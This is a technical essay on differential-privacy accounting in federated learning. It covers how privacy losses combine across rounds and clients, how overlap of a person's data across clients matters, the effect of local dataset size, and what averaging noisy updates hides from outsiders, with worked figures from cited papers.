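# Differential-privacy budgets across many noisy clients in federated learning, and what server-side noise can restore

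## Federated averaging and how privacy loss is counted

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate holders keep to themselves. These holders, usually called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model. The method comes from work at Google by McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), who wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their mobile phones without collecting any of it. They described it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

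What a client sends can reveal what it trained on, even if the raw data never leaves the client. The standard protection is differential privacy, in which the client or the server adds enough random noise to obscure any single participant's contribution. The noise makes the model worse, and when a hundred clients each add their own, round after round, it is also hard to tell how much privacy anyone has lost. Researchers disagree about whether the clients' losses add up, and several proposals have the server add, subtract or cancel noise to improve the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Judging those proposals requires a few definitions, starting with the training procedure.

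### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues named their algorithm FederatedAveraging, or FedAvg. Each round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches. For each batch, it computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and moves the model's parameters a small step the other way. It may pass over its data several times. It then sends the trained model back to the server, which averages the models it receives, weighting each client by its share of the training examples. The average becomes the shared model for the next round.

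In each round of federated averaging (FedAvg), clients train separate copies of the same shared model, and the server averages the resulting parameters. The shared starting point matters because averaging separately trained neural networks does not always produce a good one. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. Their average was a bad model when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than the standard alternative at the time. It was designed to save bandwidth, but having fewer rounds also matters for privacy, because each round releases a new result computed from the same people's data.

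The original algorithm contains no privacy noise. Private versions usually have the client send its update, meaning the trained model minus the model it received, and they put a limit on the update's size. An update is a long list of numbers, one per parameter, and its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the norm exceeds a limit C, the client or the server shrinks the whole update until its norm equals C:

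u → u · min(1, C / ‖u‖)

This step, called clipping, keeps the update's direction and caps its length. *Differential Privacy*, a documentation page for the open-source federated-learning framework Flower, describes both a fixed limit and an adaptive one that tracks the typical length of the clients' updates. After clipping, the server averages the updates and adds the average to the old model. If all m clients have equal weight, each can move the average by at most C/m, whatever its data.

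Clipping alone hides very little. In a footnote, McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a model that represents text only by which words occur in it. A word the user never typed has no effect on the model's error on that user's text, so its entry in the gradient is zero, and the non-zero entries amount to a list of the user's vocabulary. Image networks have dense gradients and are harder to attack, but attacks on them still succeed. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, a review of more than 70 papers, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2024) point to attacks that reconstruct training data from the parameters a client shares and to others that infer whether a particular record was in the training set.

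The finished model can also leak whole images and snippets of text, according to *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post by the US standards institute NIST. The post cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who extracted social security numbers from language models and found that training with differential privacy stopped the attack.

### Differential privacy, sensitivity and μ

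The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for the data of one protected unit, for instance one record. Such a pair are neighbours. In the form that Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, use, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every pair of neighbours and every set E of possible outputs satisfy

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

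When δ is zero, one unit's data can make any output at most e^ε times more likely. That factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1, and 22,000 for ε = 10. A positive δ allows for rare outputs on which the bound fails. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, suggests a δ of at most one in a million with an ε of about 1, and Fu and colleagues recommend keeping δ below one divided by the number of records.

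People use ε for both the privacy loss a procedure incurs and the privacy budget, which is the most loss it is allowed. Steinke compares the budget to money: spending more of it on one part of a system gives a more accurate answer there but leaves less for the other parts.

How much noise a given ε requires depends on sensitivity, the most that one unit's data can change the quantity to be released, before any noise. For a quantity q that is a list of numbers,

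Δ = max ‖q(D) − q(D′)‖,

where the maximum runs over all pairs of neighbours. Clipping matters because it puts a known ceiling on Δ. The Gaussian mechanism then releases q(D) plus independent noise on each coordinate, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The noise is equally strong in every direction, so an observer trying to tell D from D′ can learn only from the noisy value along the line that joins q(D) to q(D′). The privacy guarantee therefore does not depend on the number of parameters, but the noise does more damage as that number grows, because it is added to every parameter while the limit C applies to the whole update. NIST gives model size as the reason differential privacy reduces accuracy more in deep networks than in regressions or decision trees.

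All that counts for privacy is the ratio

μ = Δ / σ,

the parameter of what Dong and colleagues call Gaussian differential privacy. A release with parameter μ makes D and D′ at least as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions of standard deviation 1 whose means lie μ apart, for someone who sees a single draw. In their judgement μ = 0.5 is reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline, while at μ = 3 hardly any protection remains, because an attacker can hold both kinds of error, false alarms and misses, to about 7 per cent. Another way to read the number is as a guessing game. If the odds at the start are even, the best possible guess between D and D′ is right with probability Φ(μ/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, a 2024 paper, works from this end and chooses σ directly from the error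 rates that an attacker should face.

Each μ corresponds to a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. Dong and colleagues state the conversion:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

A mechanism has parameter μ if and only if it satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy at every point on this curve, so a single (ε, δ) pair gives only part of the guarantee.

An older formula, σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, is still widely used. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that it adds more noise than necessary. It also holds only for ε below 1, and they proved that no formula that scales the noise in proportion to 1/ε can hold for arbitrarily large ε. Their exact condition, equivalent to the curve above, reduced the noise variance by at least a third in their experiments. Flower's documentation and the review by Fu and colleagues both still give the older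 formula without stating that ε must be below 1.

### Whose data, and who is looking

The definition does not specify what a "unit" is, and federated learning has three candidates: a record, a client, and a person with data at several clients. Fu and colleagues distinguish the first two, which are the most common. Record-level protection hides one record in a client's dataset, such as one scan among a hospital's thousands. Client-level protection hides whether a client took part at all, including all the data it holds. Many papers call this "user-level" protection, which is harmless when each client is one person's phone but wrong when a client is a hospital with many patients or when one patient has files at several hospitals. Neither a record-level nor a client-level figure measures the privacy loss of a person with data at several clients.

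A privacy guarantee weakens when it is extended from a smaller unit to a larger one. Dong and colleagues prove that a release with parameter μ for one unit has parameter kμ for a group of k units that change together, and that in general no better bound exists. Under a record-level guarantee of μ = 0.25, a patient with ten records at one hospital may therefore have a guarantee of only μ = 2.5.

A guarantee also depends on who sees the output. The server receives each client's upload, which is the update as sent, including any noise the client has added. An outsider sees only the aggregate (the sum or average of a round's uploads) or the resulting model. Other clients count as outsiders here because they receive only the shared model. Fu and colleagues report that record-level work generally treats the server as "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but studies whatever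 it receives, whereas client-level work often assumes a fully trusted server. The same ε can therefore represent different privacy guarantees in different papers.

In one of the two standard placements of noise, clients trust the server and upload their updates without noise. The server clips the updates if the clients have not, averages them, adds noise to the average and publishes the result. Flower gives the standard deviation of that noise as z · C/m, where m is the number of clients in the round and z is a multiplier that the operator chooses. Since one client can move the average by C/m, the privacy loss to an outsider is μ = 1/z. There is no guarantee against the server, which sees every update without noise.

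When clients do not trust the server, each one adds noise to its own update before uploading it. This local noise must be large enough to protect a single upload on its own, so a client must scale it to the full C rather than C/m. *Shuffled Model of Federated Learning* (Girgis, Data and colleagues, 2020) defines central privacy by comparing the server's output on two datasets that differ in one entry, and local privacy by comparing what a single client sends under any two values of its data. According to the paper, the local approach is known to give poor learning performance, and Flower's documentation also warns of a loss of accuracy. In some systems, each client adds only a small share of the noise needed and relies on secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, to keep its separate upload from the server. This is not local noise in the sense above, because one client's share is too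 small to protect its upload on its own.

### A hundred clients with noise of standard deviation 4

All the arithmetic uses one example, in which a hundred clients take part in every round. Each client clips its update to norm 1, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4 to every coordinate, and uploads the result. The server averages the hundred uploads with equal weights. The unit of protection is one client, and the observer is the server.

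If a client is absent, the comparison is with an upload that contains noise and nothing else. Its presence or absence changes its own update by at most 1, so Δ = 1 and the server's view of that client costs

μ = 1/4 = 0.25 per round.

At δ = 10⁻⁵ the exact conversion gives ε ≈ 0.93. The client's participation can then make any event at most about 2.5 times as likely, plus an added probability of at most 10⁻⁵. In the guessing game, a server that starts from even odds is right about 55 per cent of the time. The same noise also gives ε = 0.5 with δ ≈ 0.0027, or ε = 1 with δ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶. The older formula would give ε ≈ 1.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is outside its valid range. Reaching 0.93 by that formula would take noise of about 5.2 instead of 4.

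The privacy loss depends on the choice of neighbours. The strict local definition compares any two updates that the client might have sent, and two clipped updates that point in opposite directions are a distance of 2 apart. This gives μ = 0.5, or ε ≈ 1.99. A single record could in principle change the update that much, so μ = 0.5 is also the safe figure for one record inside a client whose only protection is a clipped and noised update. The example continues to compare presence with absence, so it uses μ = 0.25.

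### Four rules for combining releases

A training run consists of many rounds, and small privacy losses add up. Steinke illustrates this with an employer who pays for staff health care and sees a running count of employees in cancer treatment. A single count identifies nobody, but if the count rises by one on the day a particular employee is away for a medical appointment, the employer learns something about that employee by comparing the two counts. Sequential composition is the rule for such cases, where several releases use the same unit's data.

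Under basic composition, the ε values of separate releases add, and so do the δ values. When δ is zero, each release can change the probability of its output by a factor of at most e^ε. If the releases use independent noise, the probability of a particular series of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities, so k releases can change it by a factor of at most e^(kε).

Basic composition reckons with the worst output in every release at once. Steinke works through a case with Laplace noise, a standard alternative to Gaussian noise, in which the full kε arises only if all k noise draws come out positive, an event of probability 2^(−k). Advanced composition uses this fact. It treats the privacy loss of each release as a random quantity, sometimes large and sometimes small or even negative, and bounds the sum with high probability instead of with certainty. For k releases that each satisfy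 pure ε₀-differential privacy, the total is

ε = k·ε₀²/2 + ε₀ · √(2k · ln(1/δ)).

When ε₀ is small, the second term dominates and the loss grows roughly as the square root of k. A hundred releases at ε₀ = 0.1 give a total loss of 10 by simple addition and about 5.8 by this formula with δ = 10⁻⁶. The formula is not tight, and in the comparisons in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), advanced composition gave values about 30 to 40 per cent above the best possible value.

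For Gaussian noise the bookkeeping is simpler and exact. Successive releases are equivalent to one release of a longer list of numbers, and lengths in different coordinates combine by Pythagoras, so

μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_k²).

Dong and colleagues prove that this holds even when each release depends on earlier ones, as it does in training, where every round starts from the previous round's model. If one of the hundred clients takes part in every round, the server's view of that client develops as follows.

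| Rounds | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | ε by basic composition (δ grows too) | Best guess right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 3.7 | 60% |
| 16 | 1 | 4.38 | 14.8 | 69% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13.2 | 92.6 | 89% |

By the hundredth round, basic composition overstates ε sevenfold, even though its δ is a hundred times larger. Advanced composition does little better. For a hundred rounds at (0.93, 10⁻⁵), it gives an ε of about 87, because its first term grows in proportion to k and an ε₀ near 1 is too large for the square-root term to dominate. Most of the overstatement comes from reducing each round to one (ε, δ) pair before combining them. It is better to track μ through the whole run and convert once at the end. Even with exact accounting, the privacy loss is worrying. If the noise leaves the server's guess barely better than a coin toss after one round, the server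 can still guess correctly nine times in ten after a hundred.

Under the post-processing property, computation on outputs that are public or that the observer already has adds no privacy loss, provided that it does not use the private data again. Any event defined on the processed result is also an event on the original output, so the original bound covers it. Once a client has protected its upload, the server can average it with others, update the model and send the model out without adding to that client's loss from the upload. Balle and Wang use the same property to clean up noisy releases. Because the distribution of the noise is public, standard statistical estimators can bring the released values closer to the truth without further privacy loss.

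Parallel composition applies when the releases come from disjoint data, and the total privacy loss is then the largest single loss instead of the sum. Smith, Asghar and colleagues (2021) prove this for μ as well as ε in *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy*. They show that releases with parameters μ₁ to μ_k on disjoint parts of a dataset have a combined parameter of max(μ₁, …, μ_k). If one record changes, only the part containing it is affected, so the releases from the other parts keep the same distribution and don't help an observer detect the change. This argument works only if the parts are disjoint for the unit being protected. Splitting a dataset by record keeps each record in one part, but a person may have records in two parts, and that person's losses accumulate as they do in sequential composition. The disagreement over federated budgets begins with which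 of the two rules applies to uploads from different clients.

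## Summing privacy budgets across clients

Some published analyses add up the clients' privacy losses, while others take the largest single loss. Both rules are sound, but they bound different things. If each client sends an upload with a privacy loss of ε = 0.1, basic composition gives a total of 10 for a hundred clients and 100 for a thousand. Under this rule, every new client makes the whole system less private, even if it adds as much noise as the others, and a system of a million phones has no meaningful guarantee. Taking the largest loss gives 0.1 for any number of these clients.

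### Two analyses that compose over clients

Alam, Shukla and Rao (2023), in *Near-optimal Differentially Private Client Selection in Federated Settings*, study how clients decide whether to take part in a task. The server wants a certain number of participants. At each step it counts how many came forward and broadcasts a price signal, which falls after too many and rises after too few. Each client has a private cost function and answers yes or no at random, with a probability that depends on the signal, its costs and its past participation. Since someone who sees the answers might work back to the costs, Alam and colleagues add randomised response, an old survey technique. A client whose draw comes out "no" flips a second, biased coin and takes part anyway if the coin so decides. They derive a loss ε_i for each client from this second flip. (Their derivation checks only the answer "yes".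 A "no" still reveals that the first draw was "no", which is a separate weakness and does not affect how the ε_i combine.)

They then apply sequential composition to the population. If client i's mechanism has loss ε_i, the combined mechanism of all N clients has loss Σε_i. If each of the 1,200 clients in their simulation had a loss of 1, the network's loss would be 1,200, and a bound of e^1200 on a ratio of probabilities rules out nothing. Perhaps for that reason, they divide by N in their next theorem, describe the network as private "on average", and plot this average. The average is closer to what a client would want to know, because it equals each client's loss when all clients are alike. But it doesn't guarantee any particular client's privacy, since a client can have a loss of 3 in a population that averages 1.

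A more elaborate version appears in work on clients whose data differ widely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FedFed*, have each client split every image into two parts. One part carries most of what a classifier needs, and the other holds most of the visual detail. The client keeps the detail, adds Gaussian noise to the rest and sends it to the server, which pools the noisy parts into a dataset that all clients can train on. For the system as a whole, Yang and colleagues treat k clients as k successive queries. The total ε is the smallest of three expressions, one of which is kε and another

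kε · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) + ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ̂)),

where δ̂ is extra slack that the analyst chooses.

Neither the theorem nor its proof in the appendix uses the fact that the clients hold different images. Yet the paper's definition of privacy compares datasets that differ in a single entry, and its experiments partition standard image collections among 10 or 100 clients, so each entry is held by only one client. Under that definition, the k-fold bound is valid but much too large. The bound also covers only the pooled features, although in the published pseudocode the clients then upload classifiers trained partly on their raw images, with no noise.

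### Only the uploads that change count

A short calculation shows where the two rules part. Let client i hold data x_i and send an upload y_i with pure privacy loss ε_i (δ = 0), and let the clients draw their noise independently. The probability of a whole set of uploads is then the product of the separate probabilities. Comparing two possible states of the world, x and x′, gives

P(y | x) / P(y | x′) = ∏ P_i(y_i | x_i) / P_i(y_i | x′_i).

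Each factor is at most e^(ε_i). If a client's data are the same in x and x′, its factor is exactly 1, because its upload has the same distribution in both cases. The joint loss is therefore at most the sum of ε_i over the clients whose data differ.

The total privacy loss depends on how many clients hold the data that the guarantee is meant to hide. If the two states differ in one record held by one client, the sum contains only that client's ε_i, and the worst case over all records is the largest ε_i. The other clients have the same data in both states, so each multiplies the ratio by 1 and adds nothing to the loss. If the two states differ at every client, the loss is the full Σε_i. Both results require the clients' noise to be independent.

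Smith and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian noise, the maximum rule holds even when each release depends on the outputs of earlier ones. This matters in federated training because a client starts from a model that other clients' uploads have already shaped.

*On the Choice of Databases in Differential Privacy Composition* (Hartmann, Bindschaedler and West, 2022) develops the same observation into a general theory. In standard composition theorems, an attacker faces k databases and tries to tell only whether the target's record is in all of them or in none. Hartmann and colleagues instead represent the record's membership as a string of k bits, one per database, and let the attacker compare any two strings, or any two probability distributions over strings. When the attacker compares two particular strings, only the databases where the strings differ contribute to the privacy loss.

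They also prove that the standard bound still holds for every such comparison. An analyst who composes over all clients therefore never understates the loss, and neither do the results of Alam and colleagues on the sum or of Yang and colleagues on k-fold composition. The overstatement matters in practice because an operator with a fixed privacy budget who believes that losses add over clients will ask each client for far more noise than its privacy requires, or will turn clients away.

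The size of the overstatement depends on the formula. For the hundred releases at ε = 0.1, basic composition gives 10. Hartmann and colleagues quote a version of advanced composition with kε · (e^ε − 1) in place of Steinke's kε²/2, and it gives 5.85 with an extra δ′ of 10⁻⁵. The expression from *FedFed* gives about 5.3. All three figures are for data that all hundred clients hold, but a person whose data lie with only one client has a loss of 0.1.

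The same calculation in terms of μ gives the figures below for the hundred clients with noise of standard deviation 4. The observer is again the server, which sees every upload in one round.

| What the observer tries to tell apart | Uploads that differ | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client present or absent | 1 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| A person known to be either client 3 or client 7 | 2 | 0.35 | 1.36 |
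| A person behind four clients, present or absent | 4 | 0.5 | 1.99 |
| A person behind all hundred clients, present or absent | 100 | 2.5 | 13.2 |

Hartmann and colleagues illustrate the easily overlooked entry with two uploads using a company whose employees each work at exactly one of its k subsidiaries, each of which keeps its own database. If the attacker wants to know whether someone works for the company at all, the privacy loss is the largest loss of any one database. If the attacker already knows that the person works there and wants to know where, moving the person from one subsidiary to another changes two databases, so the two worst losses have to be composed. The simple maximum rule therefore covers adding or removing a record, or changing it within one client's database. It does not cover a record that may move between clients, but even then only two losses are composed, however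 many clients there are.

The full sum also has a legitimate use when the secret concerns all the clients together. Suppose a group of banks train a fraud model together and want to hide whether a particular kind of attack has hit all of them. Every bank's data differ between the two possibilities, so every upload carries some evidence, and the evidence accumulates. With a hundred banks at μ = 0.25 each, an observer's best guess after one round would be as good as its guess about a single client after a hundred rounds. The sum in the client-selection work likewise bounds how well an observer could distinguish two complete lists of all 1,200 clients' private data. However, Alam and colleagues set out to protect each client's own costs and participation, for which the relevant figure is the client's own ε_i.

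A paper may describe privacy losses as additive even when its analysis uses the maximum. In *Optimal Strategies for Federated Learning Maintaining Client Privacy*, Bhaskar, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) consider clients such as hospitals that protect individual records against the server. They correctly state the parallel composition theorem, in which the total loss is the largest single loss, but then write that it demonstrates "the additive nature of privacy parameters". Their main privacy claim is consistent with the theorem but not with addition, because it gives the whole scheme the same (ε, δ) as a single client's training, whereas adding the losses of k clients would give kε. They also state the theorem for pure ε but apply it to training with a positive δ, a case covered by the more general theorem of Smith and colleagues.

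### One person, many clients

For a person with data at several clients, such as the owner of a phone, a tablet and a laptop that all take part in training, the loss composes over those clients only. Writing S for that set of clients, the Gaussian version is

μ_person = √(Σ μ_i² over i in S),

and the system's guarantee for people is the largest such value that any person can have. If S never has more than one member, this reduces to the maximum rule. If somebody can appear everywhere, it becomes the full sequential rule.

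The hospital example of Hartmann and colleagues shows that a fact about the world can limit S. A government agency collects a year of data on overnight hospital patients and runs one private query on each hospital's database. A year has 365 nights, so nobody can be an overnight patient at more than 365 hospitals. The loss from revealing that someone was a patient anywhere is therefore at most the composition of the 365 worst queries, however many hospitals the country has. If the attacker knows that the person was in hospital but not where, the limit doubles to 730 queries, because the two possible histories could each contain 365 hospitals with none in common.

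The figures below assume a country with 1,000 hospitals and a privacy loss of 0.1 per query. Advanced composition again adds an extra δ′ of 10⁻⁵.

| Databases composed | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no use of the limit) | 100 | 25.7 |
| 730 (which hospitals?) | 73 | 20.6 |
| 365 (any hospital at all?) | 36.5 | 13.0 |
| 1 (a patient of one hospital) | 0.1 | no composition needed |

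The limit of 365 is extreme, and a realistic patient with three or four hospital stays has a much smaller privacy loss. But differential privacy has to hold for everyone in the data, so the system's guarantee must be based on the most exposed person the analyst cannot rule out.

Frank McSherry's original 2009 parallel composition theorem can also handle this example, though less well. It treats a person with data in 365 databases as 365 changed records and multiplies the largest ε by 365. Hartmann and colleagues use only the 365 largest losses, which gives a lower total if some hospitals add more noise than others. They can also combine those losses using an advanced composition theorem, which accounts for the drop from 36.5 to 13.0.

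How large S can be depends partly on how people come to be in the data. Hartmann and colleagues compare two software vendors. One sells its applications only as a bundle, so a user appears in every application's database or in none, and the standard sum over databases is exactly right. The other sells them separately, so a user may appear in any subset of the databases. An attacker may then want to know only whether someone uses at least one of the applications, perhaps because they all contain the same vulnerable code.

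If that attacker considers every non-empty subset equally likely, basic composition over k databases with loss ε each gives

ε_total = ln[((1 + e^ε)^k − 1) / (2^k − 1)].

For a hundred databases at ε = 0.1, this comes to about 5.1, roughly half the worst-case 10, because a random subset contains about half of the databases. The saving disappears against an attacker who knows more. For example, someone who has seen the target use twenty particular applications can do better than the formula allows, so the worst-case figure is safer to publish.

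Someone also has to determine how many clients can hold data about the same person. Smith and colleagues study the analogous problem for queries on a single dataset, where the relevant number is the maximum overlap, which is the size of the largest group of queries that could all touch the same row. A custodian who holds the dataset and knows the queries can compute or at least bound this number, though the exact problem is NP-hard in the number of queries. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that a chain of shops could find the largest number of branches any one customer has bought from and treat that number as public. They also suggest making a reasoned assumption, such as that nobody eats at more than three restaurants a day.

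Federated learning makes it harder to count how many clients hold the same person's data, because no party sees all the data and clients usually cannot compare their lists of patients or customers without revealing them. In practice, the operator has to assume a limit on that number. An operator who assumes no overlap should say so next to the reported ε, because its value depends on that assumption.

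In the hundred-client example, the figure of 2.5 for a person behind every client assumes that each client is one of that person's devices, which would upload pure noise if the person were absent. When the clients are hospitals and a patient supplies one record among thousands at each, the safe figure is the record-level μ = 0.5 per hospital. The total over a hundred hospitals is then 5, and an observer could guess correctly more than 99 per cent of the time.

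### Smaller local datasets, larger losses

Even if privacy losses do not add across clients, ε can rise with the number of clients in experiments. Karatas, Ertug and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Architecture*, trained small neural networks on medical and banking data split equally among 3, 5 or 10 clients. With bank marketing data, ε after ten rounds was 0.3566 for three clients and 0.6785 for ten. With a smaller diabetes dataset, it was 1.2719 for three and 2.4189 for ten. They attribute the rise to each client having fewer records when the same data is split among more clients, and the arithmetic supports this explanation.

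Their clients protect individual records by differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each training step the client draws a small random batch of its records, clips each record's gradient, adds noise to the total and moves the model. A record contributes only to the batches that contain it, and an observer does not know which those are, so a smaller chance of selection means a smaller loss. Yang and colleagues and Bhaskar and colleagues both quote the standard rule, which holds within certain limits on ε. Up to a constant,

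ε ≈ q · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / σ,

where q is the chance that a given record is in a batch, T the number of steps and σ the noise relative to the clipping limit.

Now let m clients share n records equally, with batches of size B and E passes over the data in total. Each client has n/m records, so q = Bm/n. Each client also needs fewer steps to get through its data, T = En/(Bm). Multiplying gives

q√T = √(E · B · m / n).

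Each client's privacy loss thus grows with the square root of m/n, the reciprocal of the number of records per client. Going from three clients to ten should raise ε by a factor of √(10/3) ≈ 1.83. Karatas and colleagues' figures rise by a factor of 1.90 on both datasets. If the ε values had been sums over clients, the extra terms would have raised them by a further factor of 3.3, making the increase about sixfold.

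The levels, as well as the ratios, can be checked against a common approximation for repeated noisy batches, μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)). The clients used batches of 16 and made five passes per round for ten rounds, with σ = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Applied to a single client, ignoring the others, the approximation gives values close to those reported.

| Dataset | Clients | Training records per client (approx.) | Reported ε | ε computed for one client alone |
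|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 3 | 3,000 | 0.3566 | 0.36 |
| Bank | 10 | 900 | 0.6785 | 0.69 |
| Diabetes | 3 | 300 | 1.2719 | 1.26 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 90 | 2.4189 | 2.46 |

Karatas and colleagues kept the noise at σ = 5 throughout their experiments, and the privacy loss rose because each record was in a larger share of the batches. To prevent the rise, a client would need about 1.8 times as much noise with ten clients as with three. They describe the mechanism slightly differently, writing that differential privacy adds more noise when the dataset is smaller, which uses up ε faster.

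Karatas and colleagues balanced the two classes in their diabetes data with SMOTE, which creates artificial records by interpolating between real ones, before dividing the data among clients. A patient's measurements can therefore enter several artificial records, and these may go to different clients. The clients' data are then no longer disjoint by patient, and a per-record ε of 2.4189 does not bound such a patient's privacy loss. In a real deployment, each hospital would have to balance its own data, which would at least keep the artificial records derived from a patient's data at one hospital.

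An earlier experiment in *Federated Learning with Bayesian Differential Privacy* (Triastcyn and Faltings, 2019) comes closer to separating the number of clients from the size of their datasets. It compared two ways of accounting for the privacy of individual records when each client adds noise during its own training. The experiment measured Bayesian differential privacy, a weaker notion that assumes the protected record comes from the same distribution as the rest of the data. Its ε values are therefore not comparable with the others here, but the accounting schemes are still informative.

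In the "parallel" scheme, each client computes its privacy loss from its own dataset, with q equal to its batch size divided by its own number of records, and the server takes the maximum over clients. In the "sequential" scheme, each client instead divides its batch size by the number of records across all clients, and the server adds up the privacy losses. ε grew faster under the maximum in every setting tested, with 100 and with 1,000 clients, although one would expect the sum to be larger.

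This results from the sampling rates. When the sampling rate q is small, the privacy loss per step grows roughly with q². Under the sequential scheme, m equal clients each contribute (B/n)², which sums to m(B/n)². Under the parallel scheme, a single client's loss is (Bm/n)², or m²(B/n)². The maximum is m times the sum because the two schemes combine different per-client losses. Triastcyn and Faltings give the same explanation, noting that a client that does not know the size of the whole dataset has to assume that each of its few records matters a great deal.

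Going from 100 to 1,000 clients did not generally change how fast ε grew under the parallel scheme. Each client held the same amount of data at either scale, 600 images in the tests with handwritten digits and about 350 in those with retina scans. The one exception was a test with unevenly distributed digits, where ε grew more slowly with more clients. Triastcyn and Faltings suspect that this was because training was more stable. Karatas and colleagues instead kept the total amount of data fixed, so local datasets shrank as clients were added, and the privacy loss rose. Together, the two experiments suggest that the smaller local datasets caused the rise.

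The larger test also has a flaw. A thousand clients with 600 images each need 600,000 images, but the digit collection has only 60,000 for training, so each image appears about ten times on average. Triastcyn and Faltings justify taking the maximum by saying that the clients' updates within a round are independent. But the maximum requires the clients' data to be disjoint, because sequential composition applies to independent releases too. If ten clients hold a person's image, that person's privacy loss in terms of μ would be about √10 ≈ 3.2 times the loss from a single client.

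The lower figure from the sequential scheme depends on treating every batch as a random draw from the pooled data of all clients. An attacker who knows which hospital treated a patient knows that only this hospital's batches can contain the patient's record, so the relevant rate against that attacker is the local one. Triastcyn and Faltings recommend the sequential scheme for the privacy of the shared model, provided that clients may learn the total number of records, but note that it does not bound what an individual client's update reveals. A patient who is worried about the server must rely on the parallel figure, which is computed from the hospital's own dataset.

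## What averaging noisy updates does to the privacy loss

Averaging the noisy uploads does not change what the server knows about each client, but it can greatly reduce what everyone else learns. The ε for a single training run can therefore be ten or more times larger for the server than for everyone else.

### The server has already seen the uploads

The server receives each client's upload separately before it computes an average. Averaging is post-processing, so it cannot increase the privacy loss, but it cannot reduce the loss with respect to the server either, because the server still has the individual uploads. In the example of a hundred clients with noise of standard deviation 4, each client's privacy loss with respect to the server is μ = 0.25 both before and after averaging.

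The server could delete the uploads after computing the average. This would lower the risk from a later break-in, but clients would have to trust the server to do it, and local noise is meant for clients who do not trust the server.

### The derivation of μ/√m for outsiders

In *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026) define one privacy guarantee against an honest-but-curious server that sees every noisy upload, and another against a third party who sees only the aggregates the server releases. They show that if m clients are each μ-private towards the server, the whole algorithm is μ/√m-private towards the third party. The unit of protection is one record at one client.

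The argument is clearest for FedSGD, a relative of FedAvg in which clients upload a gradient at every step instead of a trained model. Client i holds n_i of the N records in the system, and training lasts K rounds. In each round, the client averages its records' gradients, each of norm at most B, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ_i = 2B√K / (μ · n_i).

Replacing one record changes the client's average gradient by at most 2B/n_i. Dividing this bound by the noise scale σ_i gives a privacy loss to the server of μ/√K per round, and over K rounds these losses combine to μ.

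The server then gives client i the weight n_i/N. In the weighted sum, the replaced record can change the result by at most (n_i/N) · (2B/n_i) = 2B/N. The same weight turns the client's noise into noise of standard deviation 2B√K/(μN), which is equal for all clients. Independent noises add by their variances, so m of them together have √m times that standard deviation. An outsider's loss per round is therefore

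(2B/N) ÷ (√m · 2B√K/(μN)) = μ/√(mK),

and over K rounds it comes to μ/√m. The weighting shrinks the record's influence and its own client's noise by the same factor, so the whole gain comes from the noise of the other m − 1 clients.

That gain depends on the weights. For general weights w_i, the same calculation gives an outsider's loss of

μ · (w_i/n_i) / √(Σ_j (w_j/n_j)²),

which equals μ/√m for every client only if the weights are proportional to the numbers of records. Auddy and colleagues also derive the weights that minimise their bound on the model's error. These favour large clients more strongly, so a record at a large client would get less than the full reduction. The effect can be severe when all clients add equal noise whatever their size. If one hospital in the hundred-client example had half the total weight and the other 99 shared the rest, outsiders' loss for that hospital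 would be 0.249, because its own noise would make up nearly all the noise in the average.

The result also requires a clipping limit B that reveals nothing about the data. In their simulations, Auddy and colleagues set B from the clients' gradients and ignore the small privacy leak this causes, though they suggest using a tenth of μ to choose B privately.

Auddy and colleagues need further assumptions for FedAvg, where a client takes several noisy steps before each upload. Changing one record alters every local step, so the training paths with and without the change could drift apart. They assume that the loss function is strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and smooth (its gradient changes at a limited rate). Under these conditions, which neural networks do not meet, each step brings the two paths closer together if the step size is small enough.

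Another weakness of the FedAvg proof is that it uses the rate at which paths converge to measure how much earlier noise survives. That rate gives only an upper limit on the surviving noise, and a privacy guarantee needs a lower limit. The hundred-client example avoids both problems because each client adds its noise once, after training and clipping. The √m then follows from the averaging alone, including for neural networks.

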